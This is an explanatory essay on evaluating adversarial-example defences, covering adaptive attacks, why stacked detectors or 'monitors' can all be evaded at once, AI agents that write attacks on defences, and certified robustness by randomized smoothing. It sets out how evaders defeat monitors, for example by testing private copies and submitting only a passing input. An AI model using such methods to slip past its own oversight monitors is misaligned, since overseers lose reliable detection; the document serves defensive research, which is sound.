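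An attack with an unlimited budget should always succeed, since the attacker could replace the photograph with a picture of something else. Tramèr and colleagues noticed a problem with a defence based on error-correcting codes, whose designers reported nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, that budget is enough to turn every image the same grey. With ten equally common labels, no classifier could then be right more than 10% of the time. The designers had cited the same results as evidence that their gradients were sound, because accuracy fell as the budget grew. The attack had been failing because of a numerically unstable calculation at the end of the network. Tramèr and colleagues removed that calculation and strengthened the attack, and accuracy at a budget of 0.031 fell from the reported 57% to under 5%.

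This check needs an adjustment for monitors. If a trade-off is forced, even an unlimited budget won't get an evader past both monitors, so failure isn't evidence of a faulty search. The evaluator can loosen the monitors' thresholds until some known case achieves the evader's goal and passes both monitors, then test whether the search finds such a case. If it doesn't, its failure at the original thresholds is weak evidence that the trade-off is forced.

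Random sampling is another useful comparison, because it should not find adversarial examples that a gradient search misses. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget. Someone evaluating a monitor can likewise generate random variants of a case that reaches the goal and count how many get past the monitor. But random sampling can also succeed for reasons other than a hidden gradient. In the 2020 study, random changes brought one digit classifier's accuracy below 50% after a few thousand tries. This classifier used random numbers internally and mislabelled even unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could submit the same image repeatedly until the classifier mislabelled it.

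The last sign is that a larger budget does not help. Every change that a small budget allows is also possible with a large one, so a much larger budget should clearly raise the success rate. For monitors, the budget is how much the evader may give up, such as message length or task performance, and the evaluator can plot the success rate against it. In a real trade-off, this curve stays at zero until the budget reaches the minimum that evasion requires. In the earlier linear example, that minimum is 0.4, so no search can succeed with a budget of 0.3. But the case (0.3, 0.3, 0.8) is known to work with a budget of 0.8, so a search that still finds nothing with that budget must be faulty.

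Designers still use these checks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that its defence became less accurate as the budget and the number of attack steps grew, and that a black-box attack was weaker than three white-box ones. These results are reassuring, but Athalye and colleagues warned that the checks might not catch every case. Automated checks may also miss cases. Talluri reports that 92% of the configurations flagged by one such check did hide their gradients, but this figure does not count the ones it missed.

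### A network designed to have no useful gradient

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, knew that others had broken defences of this kind and tried to build one that would withstand attack. Because earlier research had suggested that accurate classifiers will always have adversarial examples, they aimed to make these examples "evasive rather than eliminated", meaning still present but very hard to find.

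Their method keeps the k largest values in each layer's output and sets the rest to zero. If k is 2 and a layer produces 0.90, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.10, the network keeps 0.90 and 0.51. If a tiny change to the image raises the third value to 0.52, the network keeps that value instead and sets the 0.51 to zero. The next layer then receives a very different input, and the disruption can grow from layer to layer.

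Xiao and colleagues argued that this would defeat BPDA, because they knew of no smooth function that resembled such a network and expected the errors of any approximation to build up quickly across the layers. They may have been right, but their argument applies only to attacks that approximate the network with a smooth function.

Tramèr and colleagues examined how the classifier's scores changed as they moved away from an image in a random direction. The scores alternated between plateaus and jumps, all within a change of 0.1%, so the gradient at any one point described only the small plateau around it. At each step of their attack, they therefore averaged the gradients at 20,000 randomly altered copies of the image, which largely cancelled out the effects of individual plateaus.

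After 100 steps, an ordinarily trained network had 0% accuracy, down from the 13.1% its designers had reported. A version trained on adversarial images fell from 50.0% to 0.16%. Adversarial training alone would have kept far more accuracy, so the defence had weakened the network, as thermometer encoding had.

Xiao and colleagues had claimed robustness to changes of a certain size, whatever the computing time, so the attack counts against that claim even though it needed about two million gradient computations per image. Athalye and colleagues had already argued that a defence is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. A claim that the defence makes evasion take more computation would need its own evidence, including a reason why nobody could find a faster attack.

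### The thirteen defences of 2020

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues got past thirteen defences, including k-winners-take-all. The designers of twelve confirmed the results. Tramèr and colleagues had picked the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the sample was not random, but they did not select cases by whether their attacks worked. By then, nearly all defences had faced adaptive attacks from their own designers, up from almost none in 2017 and about a third in 2018.

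An attack could defeat a defence without reducing its accuracy to zero. The accuracy of one system built from adversarially trained detectors fell from 55% to 37%. Another defence fell from about 57% to 44%, close to the accuracy of the same network without the defence.

Some of the original evaluations stopped their attacks too early. One defence, a group of networks trained to differ from each other, had 48% accuracy in its original evaluation, which used attacks of only ten steps. Larger steps reduced this to 26%, and 250 steps reduced it to 10%. Repeated attempts and a second type of attack reduced it to 0%.

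### Automating adaptive attacks

Tramèr and colleagues doubted that anyone could automate adaptive attacks, because no single attack would have defeated all thirteen defences. They also pointed to AutoAttack, then the leading automated tool, which runs a fixed set of attacks. It had only partly succeeded against two defences that they broke completely, and it could not be applied directly to detectors. But this evidence was about tools that run fixed attacks, whereas an AI agent can read a defence's code and write a new attack for it, which is much closer to what a human attacker does.

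Carlini and colleagues tested such agents in AutoAdvExBench. The March 2025 version contained 51 implementations of defences from real research code and 24 simplified exercises. An agent broke a defence if it cut accuracy to less than half its normal level. The agent first had to get the defence running, then compute a gradient through it, then make a one-step attack work, and finally extend the attack to many steps.

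The best agent on real code got 31 of the 51 defences running and computed gradients for 22. It got a one-step attack to work on 13 and broke 11. Most failures came before the attack, when the agent was still trying to run the code or obtain a gradient. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of a software library. When obfuscation left the agent with a gradient that was no use for the attack, it never found the right fix. The attempts cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the model.

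By July 2025, Carlini and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4 could break 30% of the real defences, compared with 13% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two models did about equally well on the exercises, at 79% and 75%, so a test made only of exercises would have shown little of the progress on real code.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve recent defences for language models. They got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported near-zero attack success. They noted that expert humans still routinely outperformed automated attacks at the time.

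Five months later, *Claudini* (2026) reported that autonomous AI agents had written attack programs that outperformed more than thirty existing ones. Most of the gains came from recombining and tuning earlier methods, and the agents did much worse without a library of those methods. The paper argues that anyone evaluating a defence should at least use this kind of automated research.

This is only part of what Tramèr and colleagues meant by an adaptive attack. In *Claudini*, people chose the quantity to minimise, and the agents looked for better ways to minimise it. A better search would not have helped the designers in the 2020 study who chose a poor quantity. The agents in AutoAdvExBench had to design the whole attack themselves, and the strongest ensemble still broke 37% of the real defences.

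A more limited claim by Tramèr and colleagues, that no automated tool can evaluate a defence comprehensively, has held up better. Nothing in the later work contradicts it. They observed that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. An agent that invents new attacks is harder to stop this way, but its failure would still not prove that no attack exists.

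## Combining detectors and measuring the added cost

When one monitor is too weak, designers often add more, and a simple calculation makes this look very effective. Suppose three monitors each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, meaning that getting past one makes getting past the others neither easier nor harder, then one attack in a thousand gets past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

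Individual miss rates do not determine the combined miss rate. If three monitors each miss 10% of attacks and all miss the same ones, the combined miss rate is still 10%. If their misses are independent, it is 0.1%, and if no attack gets past all three, it is zero. The claim that evading one monitor trips another is stronger than independence, because it requires the other monitors to catch attacks that pass the first more often than they catch attacks in general.

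Even if the monitors' misses are independent in testing, an adaptive evader can use attacks that the testers didn't try. An evader with copies of the monitors can also test attacks in private and submit only one that works. If one attack in a thousand passes, finding one by random trial takes about a thousand attempts on average, and a gradient search may take far fewer.

Extra monitors also flag more harmless cases. Three independent monitors that each flag 5% of harmless cases will together flag 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%. To keep the total at 5%, the designer has to set each monitor to flag only about 1.7%, and each will then miss more attacks. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) got past all ten detectors they studied. One of these detectors accepted an image only if the image passed every test in a series. When they trained it on a stronger attack than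 its designers had used, it flagged 92% of harmless images from MNIST and 98% from CIFAR-10.

### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi built the detector in *Feature Squeezing* (2017) from two ways of simplifying an image, chosen to complement each other. The first rounds each pixel to one of a few brightness levels, which erases small changes to many pixels. The second, a median filter, replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, which erases large changes to a few pixels. The detector classifies the original image, the rounded copy and the smoothed copy, and flags the image if any two sets of output probabilities differ too much.

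He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether combining several weak defences produces a strong one. The table shows the average change their attacks needed, measured by Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes). The attacks succeeded on every image against both kinds of squeezing and against the complete detector.

| What the attack had to beat | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
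|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Rounding (to 1 bit on MNIST, 3 bits on CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Median filter (3×3 on MNIST, 2×2 on CIFAR-10) | 1.29 | 0.205 |
| Complete detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

Rounding MNIST images to pure black and white nearly tripled the change an attacker needed to make. Median smoothing did not increase the required change, and a larger 5×5 filter reduced it by more than half, to 0.61. On MNIST, the complete detector required a 23% larger change than rounding alone.

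On CIFAR-10, the attack images that beat the complete detector had an average distortion of 0.601, compared with 0.945 for those that beat rounding alone. The second figure is almost certainly too high because the search missed less distorted images that also beat rounding. If an image passes the complete detector, the classifier gives it nearly the same probabilities before and after rounding, so a wrong label will almost always survive the rounding. The images that averaged 0.601 should therefore beat rounding alone as well.

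Rounding leaves no useful gradient, so He and colleagues searched on a network without it and kept any images that stayed mislabelled after rounding. They also tried searching over rounded images, which needed an average change of 7.49 on MNIST, about twice as much as the first method. All these figures are upper bounds on the change needed to evade detection, so the difference between two of them may reflect the search methods more than the effect of adding a second monitor.

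He and colleagues described the changes as small even on MNIST. That is debatable for the larger ones, because Carlini and Wagner thought people would begin to notice changes to MNIST digits at an average of 3.81.

Xu, Evans and Qi objected that these success rates did not measure robustness, because the attacker had an unlimited budget. They reported success at different budgets, and suggested choosing the squeezing method at random so that attackers could not predict it. The objection is sound, but *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reports that stronger settings of existing attacks still got past the joint detector with little visible distortion. Randomness alone is probably not enough either, since attackers can average their gradients over the random choices.

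### A committee of specialists

Another defence that He and colleagues attacked came closer to explicitly claiming a trade-off. For each of the ten digits, Abbasi and Gagné trained two specialist classifiers, one on the labels that attacks most often confused with that digit and one on the remaining labels, and they added a general classifier for a total of 21. They expected each specialist to catch a few kinds of attack, so that nobody could fool all the classifiers at once.

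He et al. added the losses of all the classifiers that covered a randomly chosen wrong label. For every image, they found a change that made all of those classifiers agree on the wrong label. The average change was 2.50, which they reported as 81% larger than for a single classifier.

This figure probably overstates the added distortion. It matches a comparison with their earlier 1.38, which came from an easier attack that accepted any wrong label. Carlini and Wagner needed a distortion of 2.05 to reach a chosen label on an undefended MNIST network. If that is a fairer baseline, the committee raised the required distortion by about 22%.

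### Three unrelated detectors

He and colleagues also combined three detectors that different teams had designed separately, and tested the combination on CIFAR-10. The first is a network trained to tell natural images from attack images by their pixels. The second does the same using the classifier's inner activations. The third measures how closely an image's activations in the last hidden layer match those typical of the label the classifier gives it. The combined system flags an image if any of the three does.

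To an attacker, this is a single detector whose score D is the highest of the three scores, with an image flagged when D is above zero. He and colleagues turned the classifier and detector into one network by adding an extra label for "flagged", with the score

(D(x) + 1) · maxᵢ Fᵢ(x)

where Fᵢ(x) is the classifier's score for label i. If the highest ordinary score is 8 and D is 0.5, the extra label scores 12 and wins. If D is −0.5, it scores 4 and loses. The attacker can then run a standard attack on the new network, aiming for any wrong label except the extra one.

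The average change this required was 0.18, compared with 0.11 for the same network with no detectors, an increase of about 60%. Spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image, a change of 0.18 is about 0.003 per value, less than one step on the 256-level scale that image files normally use. The detectors made a larger change necessary, but the increase was much too small to protect anything.

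It is harder to say how much of that increase came from combining the detectors. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, the detector that read inner activations, used alone, increased the change attackers needed to make by 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227. The pixel detector increased it by less than 5%, and the third detector did not work on CIFAR-10. The combination seems to have required somewhat larger changes than its strongest detector did alone, but this comparison is rough because the two studies started from different baselines.

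He and colleagues suspected that the combination was weak because attacks on one detector often fool the others. They made attack images for each detector separately and tried them on the other two.

| Images made to beat | Also beat the pixel detector | Also beat the activation detector | Also beat the typicality detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel detector | – | 43% | 96% |
| Activation detector | 51% | – | 92% |
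| Typicality detector | 21% | 18% | – |

These percentages mean little without knowing how often an attack evades each detector when it targets none of them. Carlini and Wagner's results give a rough baseline. Their best version of the activation detector missed 19% of such attacks, and the pixel detector missed about 30%. Images made to evade one of these two evaded the other more often than its baseline rate, which is the opposite of a trade-off. Images made to evade the typicality detector evaded the others no more often than the baseline. The typicality detector was simply weak on CIFAR-10, where it scored 80% of attack images as more typical than the originals.

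The two studies may have used different thresholds, so the size of these effects is uncertain, but nothing in the table suggests that beating one detector made the others much harder to beat. An attacker who targeted all three at once did not have to rely on success against one carrying over to the others.

### Detectors trained against attacks

Some combinations have remained more effective. *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training* (Yin, Rohde and Kolouri, 2019) trains a separate detector for each label. The cat detector, for example, learns to accept ordinary pictures of cats and reject pictures of other things, even when an attacker has altered them to raise the detector's score.

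Yin and colleagues used these detectors in two ways. In the integrated version, an ordinary classifier picks a label, and the detector for that label accepts or rejects the image. The generative version has no separate classifier. It picks the label whose detector gives the highest score and rejects the image if that score is too low. They counted an altered image as properly handled if the system rejected it.

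Tramèr and colleagues initially expected this defence to withstand their attacks, because the design was simple, its gradients looked healthy, and the designers had written a sensible adaptive attack. But that attack could target the wrong detector. Once it had made the classifier call a cat a dog, for example, only the dog detector mattered, but the attack raised whichever wrong label's detector had the highest score, which might be the truck detector. The attack on the generative version had a similar problem, because raising every detector's score equally would look like progress but leave the label unchanged.

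For each of the nine wrong labels, Tramèr and colleagues altered the image until that label led by a small margin, then raised the score of that label's detector. They kept the best of the nine results. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.031 and a false-positive rate of 5%, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11% for the integrated version and from 55% to 37% for the generative one.

The generative version may have done better because its detectors also choose the label. An attacker has to raise the wrong detector's score above both the threshold and the right detector's score. In the integrated version, an ordinary classifier chooses the label, and it is easy to fool. Even the generative version was less robust than a single classifier trained with standard adversarial training.

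These figures are probably close to the true robust accuracy, though they are still upper bounds. When Tramèr and colleagues doubled the number of steps and restarted the search ten times, accuracy fell by only about one more percentage point, and they saw none of the usual signs of a failed search. They suspected that the defence could be improved, because its training teaches the wrong detectors to give altered images low scores but does not teach the right detector to keep its score high.

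### Attacks that stop deceiving people

When Yin and colleagues attacked their generative version, the altered images often showed visible features of the target class, the class the attacker wanted the system to assign. This suggests another trade-off for attackers, who usually want an image that people read one way and the classifier another. If the only images that pass the monitors also look like the target class to people, they no longer serve that purpose.

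In *DARCCC*, Frosst, Sabour and Hinton (2018) reported this effect with a check that redraws the image. Their classifier was a capsule network, which has a group of units, called a capsule, for each label. The capsule with the strongest output determines the label, and its values also describe details such as the object's position and shape. A second network uses those values to redraw the image. If someone has subtly altered a picture of a 4 so that the classifier labels it a 9, the second network tends to draw a 9, which should differ noticeably from the picture. The check flags an image when this difference is large.

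An attacker can try to reduce the difference, but Frosst and colleagues found that this typically made the image resemble the target class. In *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*, Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019) also found that such attacks worked much better when the original image already looked similar to the target class.

In *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks*, Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2020) combined this check with two more. One flags an image if another capsule's drawing is closer to it than the winning capsule's drawing. The other feeds the winning drawing back into the classifier and flags the image if the label changes. They also trained the network to give an image and its drawing the same label. They called an attack "deflected" if it passed the checks only by producing an image that people would put in the target class.

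Their adaptive attack alternated between fooling the classifier and passing the checks. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, an attacker with knowledge of the network fooled the classifier 96% of the time when ignoring the checks but only 69% when also trying to pass them. On CIFAR-10, 29% of adaptive attacks fooled the classifier without being detected, at a false-positive rate of 5%. Two earlier detectors had let through about 98% of such attacks.

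The attack may not have been the strongest one. Qin and colleagues left the second check out of the attack's objective because including it made the attack worse. They thought this might be because the drawings share background information, which makes it hard to improve the winning drawing while spoiling the others. As with other opposed gradients, this could be a real conflict or just a difficulty for their search.

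### Asking people what they saw

Qin and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to test whether the undetected images still deceived anyone. Participants saw one image at a time and chose a digit from 0 to 9, using the digit nearest the centre if there were several. They had no time limit and did not know the purpose of the study. Five people labelled each of 1,500 images.

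The images came from five groups, one of which was unaltered. Two groups contained attack images that had fooled the capsule network without being detected, one from attackers who knew the network's weights and one from attackers who did not. The other two contained the corresponding images from successful attacks on an ordinary network. No attack changed a pixel by more than 0.063.

When attackers did not know the network's weights, people gave the attacker's target label to 69.7% of the images from undetected attacks on the capsule network, compared with 14.3% for the ordinary network. Qin and colleagues counted an image only if all five people chose the same label, but did not make clear whether the total included images on which people disagreed.

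The difference is large, but the headline figure is for the weaker attackers, who did not know the network's weights. Attackers who knew the weights produced deflected images less often, so they were better at deceiving. Even the weaker attackers got some images through that people did not assign to the target class, so the trade-off was avoidable. On CIFAR-10, the attack images were harder to recognise than ordinary ones but did not reliably look like the target class.

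Deflection is also a drawback for only some attackers. An attacker who wants a camera to misread a house number may not mind if passers-by misread it too.

### Later tests of the idea

No other researchers appear to have published an attack on the complete three-check system, but some have re-examined the original check. Capsule networks combine signals from many smaller capsules, which in effect vote for a label over several rounds of reweighting. Gu, Wu and Tresp (2021) suspected that these rounds obscured the gradient, so they attacked the plain average of the votes instead in *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks*.

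They tested this on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, with a false-positive rate of 5%. Their improvement raised the share of attacks that fooled the classifier without detection from 78% to 86%, so the single check was already weak on these images. They confirmed that some undetected images had turned into the target class, while others were hard to change this way, such as those showing a large digit or one with thin strokes. The later system uses only one round of voting in its SVHN version, so the same shortcut might not help an attacker much there.

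A more recent defence shows why a resemblance to the target class can be misleading evidence. "Ensemble everything everywhere" makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network. When its designers ran an attack with an unlimited budget, starting from a blank image and aiming for "cat", the resulting image had cat-like features. This suggested that the network relied on the same features as people and that gradient attacks worked properly on it.

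Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, got a better gradient by replacing the rule for combining predictions with a simple average. They averaged that gradient over the defence's random choices, then tested the resulting images on the original defence. With a budget of 0.031, their attack reduced accuracy on 100 CIFAR-10 images to 11%, compared with 62% under a standard attack. Only some of the changes looked like features of the target class. Images made with an unlimited budget are poor evidence of what an attacker can do with a small one.

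Measurement mistakes can also favour the attacker. The first version of this evaluation had a bug that allowed changes ten times larger than the budget, and one of the defence's designers found it. Zhang and colleagues then saved their attack images and checked them with a separate program.

People have also misread some attack images made against a single strong classifier. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used adversarial training to reach 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031. They then asked people in a small study to label attack images that had fooled the classifier, and estimated from the answers that the original label no longer fitted about 10% of all the attack images.

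If that estimate is right, more than a third of the classifier's 26% error rate came from images whose original label no longer fit. Reported robust accuracy can therefore understate how often the attacker failed to fool the classifier with a small change. But this does not explain the failures of the weaker combinations, which attackers fooled with changes far too small for people to notice.

In public tests of layered safeguards for language models in 2025 and 2026, extra layers often increased the time and resources needed for evasion, but determined testers still found ways past them.

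## How certified robustness proves a minimum cost

A certificate proves that no attack within stated limits can succeed, which failed attacks cannot show. Exact verifiers can certify small networks, but as of 2019 they had not gone beyond about 100,000 units, too few for a good ImageNet classifier. Randomized smoothing avoids this difficulty by certifying a different classifier, which takes a vote over the network's answers to noisy copies of an image. Earlier researchers had proved weaker guarantees for this method. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the largest radius around an image within which the vote alone can guarantee that the classifier's answer stays the same.

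### A vote over noisy copies

The method starts from any classifier f, called the base classifier. The defender adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value in the image, runs f on the noisy image to get a label, and repeats this many times with fresh noise. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f outputs most often.

Suppose f gives the winning label with probability at least pA, and any other label with probability at most pB. Then g gives the same label to every image within a Euclidean distance of

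R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. A normally distributed quantity has a 99% chance of being less than 2.326 standard deviations above its mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326. By symmetry, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.326.

With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) = 1.16, so any image that g labels differently must be at least 1.16 away from this one. A change of length 1 could turn one black value white, or shift 1,000 values by 8 steps each on the usual 256-level scale.

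The theorem holds for any f, including a network of any size or design. It also holds however the attacker searches, so obfuscated gradients cannot inflate the result.

### Why the radius holds

When an attacker changes an image, all of its noisy copies shift with it. The noise is usually much larger than the change, so the old and new distributions of copies overlap heavily and f receives much the same inputs as before. This limits how far the winning label's share of the vote can fall, and the proof derives the limit by finding the worst possible base classifier.

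Suppose someone sees one noisy copy and has to guess whether it came from the original image or the altered one. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics, shows that the best rule is to take the ratio of the copy's probabilities under the two explanations and compare it with a threshold. When the noise around both images is Gaussian and has the same shape, this ratio depends only on how far the copy lies along the direction of the change. The worst base classifier uses the same rule, so it has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. It keeps the original label on the near side and gives another label on the far side.

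After a change of length ‖δ‖, this worst classifier still gives the original label with probability

Φ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ )

where Φ turns standard deviations back into a probability. In the example, the label starts with 99% of the vote. A change of length 0.5 leaves it with at least 91%, and a change of length 1 with at least 63%. Its guaranteed share reaches 50% at 1.16, which is the certified radius. That completes the argument for two labels. With more labels, the runner-up's share may rise as the winner's falls, and the term with pB allows for this.

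Nobody can prove a larger radius from pA and pB alone, because the flat-boundary classifier fits those probabilities and changes its label just beyond R. The linear digit classifier from earlier has this kind of boundary. It has 784 weights of size 0.1, and the image's total is 1.96. Noise with σ = 0.5 gives the total a standard deviation of 0.5 × 0.1 × √784 = 1.4, so the image is 1.4 standard deviations from the boundary and 92% of its noisy copies keep its label. The certified radius is 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7. The smallest successful attack changed every pixel by 0.025, so its length is 0.025 × √784 = 0.7, the same as the certified radius. For a neural network, the nearest input with a different label may be much further away than R.

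### What the trade-off covers

An attacker has to exceed the radius R to change g's label. If a monitor flagged every image further than R from its original, no attack image could both change the label and pass the monitor. This trade-off is forced even for white-box attackers and for attacks nobody has invented yet.

The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a system that runs the base network once on each image has no certificate. The certified radius differs between images, and some images have none. The noise level, σ, must also be comparable before and after the image is changed. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) proves that σ may vary from image to image provided that it stays constant within each certified region.

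A certificate also depends on how distance is measured. Turning a photograph by a few degrees hardly affects what people see, but it changes most of the pixel values. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certificates do not yet provide security, and point out that the usual distance measures are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts.

The certificate rules out a different label within R, but an attacker can also do damage by making g abstain. In practice g abstains when the vote is too close to call, and a change slightly shorter than R may be enough to cause a near tie.

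The monitor for large changes is the hardest part to supply. A defender usually receives only the altered image, with no original to compare it to. A defender who has the original can measure the distance, but could just as well classify the original and ignore the altered copy. Without the original, the monitor has to rely on a model of what ordinary images look like, and the theorem gives no guarantee about how well that works.

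The defender can certify the image that arrives. If its certified radius is at least r, and the attacker changed the original by at most r, then the original lies within the certified region and has the same label. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, describe this as the standard use of a certificate. But the limit on the attacker's change is an assumption that the certificate does not test.

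A certificate also does not show that the label is right. Cullen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that ignores the image and always favours the same label with probability 0.75. With σ = 0.5, the formula still gives every image a radius of 0.34.

### False certificates

A change with a large Euclidean length can be hard to see. An ImageNet photograph at the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Brightening each by 0.01 is barely visible, but the length of the change is 0.01 × √150,528 ≈ 3.9, more than three times the radius in the example.

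Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, built an attack that exploits this gap. Their Shadow Attack does not limit the length of the change. It penalises changes that are not smooth, that shift the average colour, or that affect red, green and blue differently, so the result tends to look like a soft shadow across the picture. It also searches for an image well inside the region of a wrong label by averaging the loss over 400 noisy copies at each step, which pushes nearly all of them toward the same wrong answer.

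On images where the smoothed classifier did not abstain, the attack always found an image that the classifier labelled wrongly. A stricter version that could only lighten or darken pixels succeeded 98.5% of the time. The table compares the average certified radius of natural images with that of the attack images.

| Images | σ | Natural images | Attack images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
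| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the wrong labels had larger certified radii than the right ones. Ghiasi and colleagues say the same of ImageNet, but their figures show smaller radii for attack images at the two higher noise levels. Requiring a large radius might therefore catch some attacks, but it would be risky to rely on this. To save computation, Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong labels on ImageNet, and trying more could only have increased the attack images' radii.

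Each of these certificates correctly rules out a different label within its radius, but the original photograph lies outside that radius. The attacker made a large change, which is one side of the trade-off, but faced almost no penalty because nobody was measuring the size of the change.

The same team also found this weakness when they attacked CROWN-IBP, which doesn't use smoothing but certifies a network by tracking the largest effect that small pixel changes could have on each layer. With a per-pixel budget of 0.031, the eight larger CIFAR-10 networks gave correct, certified labels to an average of 29% of natural images and wrong, certified labels to 33% of attack images.

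Later work found that certificates can also help the attacker search. An attacker who knows that no image within R has a different label can skip that region and look further out. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) develops attacks of this kind, and Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. That would not stop a white-box attacker, who can run the certification procedure privately.

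Certifying well can also conflict with resisting practical attacks. In *Randomized Smoothing under Attack*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) tested smoothing against attackers who could only query the classifier. The settings that produced large certificates differed markedly from those that stopped the attacks while keeping the classifier accurate.

### What the defender pays in accuracy

A larger σ gives a larger radius for the same vote, but the added noise hides more of the image, and ordinary networks are bad at recognising noisy images. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) applied standard smoothing with σ = 0.5 to ImageNet classifiers in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*. The smoothed classifier was correct and certified with a radius above zero on 56.5% of images when its base network had been trained on noisy images, and on 0.4% when it had not.

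Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly with a certificate at least that large. Apart from a small sampling error, it is a lower bound on robust accuracy under the same budget. The best ImageNet figures have risen considerably since 2019. The table compares Cohen and colleagues' results with those in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025). Figures in brackets are the same classifier's accuracy on unaltered images.

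| Radius | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% (67%) | 74% (79%) |
| 1.0 | 37% (57%) | 64% (79%) |
| 2.0 | 19% (57%) | 40% (68%) |
| 3.0 | 12% (44%) | 29% (68%) |

Much of the improvement came from removing the noise before classification. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) passed each noisy copy through a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, and then through an ordinary classifier. The theorem still applies because f can be any function, including a denoiser followed by a classifier. Using off-the-shelf models with no further training, they certified 71% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5.

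Hedayatnia and colleagues noticed that the denoiser sometimes estimates the noise wrongly and returns an image unlike the original. They trained the classifier on noise chosen to make these errors as harmful as possible. They tested only 100 ImageNet images, so the margin of error on the 74% figure is about nine percentage points either way. Its lead over the 2022 result is therefore uncertain, but the improvement since 2019 is much too large to be sampling error.

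The defender still gives up accuracy. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports 88.6% accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images for an undefended classifier. That classifier is a larger model from the same family as the one used for the 79% result in the table, so smoothing accounts for only part of the difference.

On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 rose from 43% in 2019 to 63% in the 2025 paper. At a radius of 1, it rose from 22% to 47%. An earlier method had already reached 63% at a radius of 0.5.

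### What the defender pays in computation

The defender can't calculate pA exactly for a neural network and has to estimate it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to find a lower limit for pA that would be wrong at most 0.1% of the time. They assumed the worst case for the other labels, pB = 1 − pA. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies get the winning label, the lower limit is about 0.989, and the radius in the example shrinks from 1.163 to about 1.145.

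The number of sampled copies also limits the radius the defender can certify. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the defender can conclude only that pA is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. With 1,000 copies, the maximum is about 2.5σ. A small radius may therefore result from a small sample rather than a nearby change of label.

Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds on a 2019 graphics card. Prediction without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies.

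Some certificates take less computation, but they usually give weaker guarantees. Zargarbashi and colleagues tune a quick test on a sample of ordinary images so that its average rate of approving images whose label has changed is at most 5%. On ImageNet, with σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.14, standard smoothing certified 70% of images using 2,000 runs of the network per image. The quick test certified 56% using 51 runs, 50 of them to choose the label. A version that used full smoothing whenever the quick test did not approve an image certified 72% and used 829 runs on average.

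The average is taken over clean images drawn from the same source as the sample, and the attacker can alter each of them. An attacker who can also choose the starting images might concentrate on the few where the test fails. This seriously weakens a claim that evasion is impossible, because the guarantee then covers most images instead of each one.

Lin and colleagues report faster certification and much higher accuracy, including 81% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, from a network trained without noise. Their method runs the network once, approximates how noise would affect its outputs, and then samples from the approximation. These figures are not comparable with those above because the confidence limit covers the error from sampling but not the error in the approximation.

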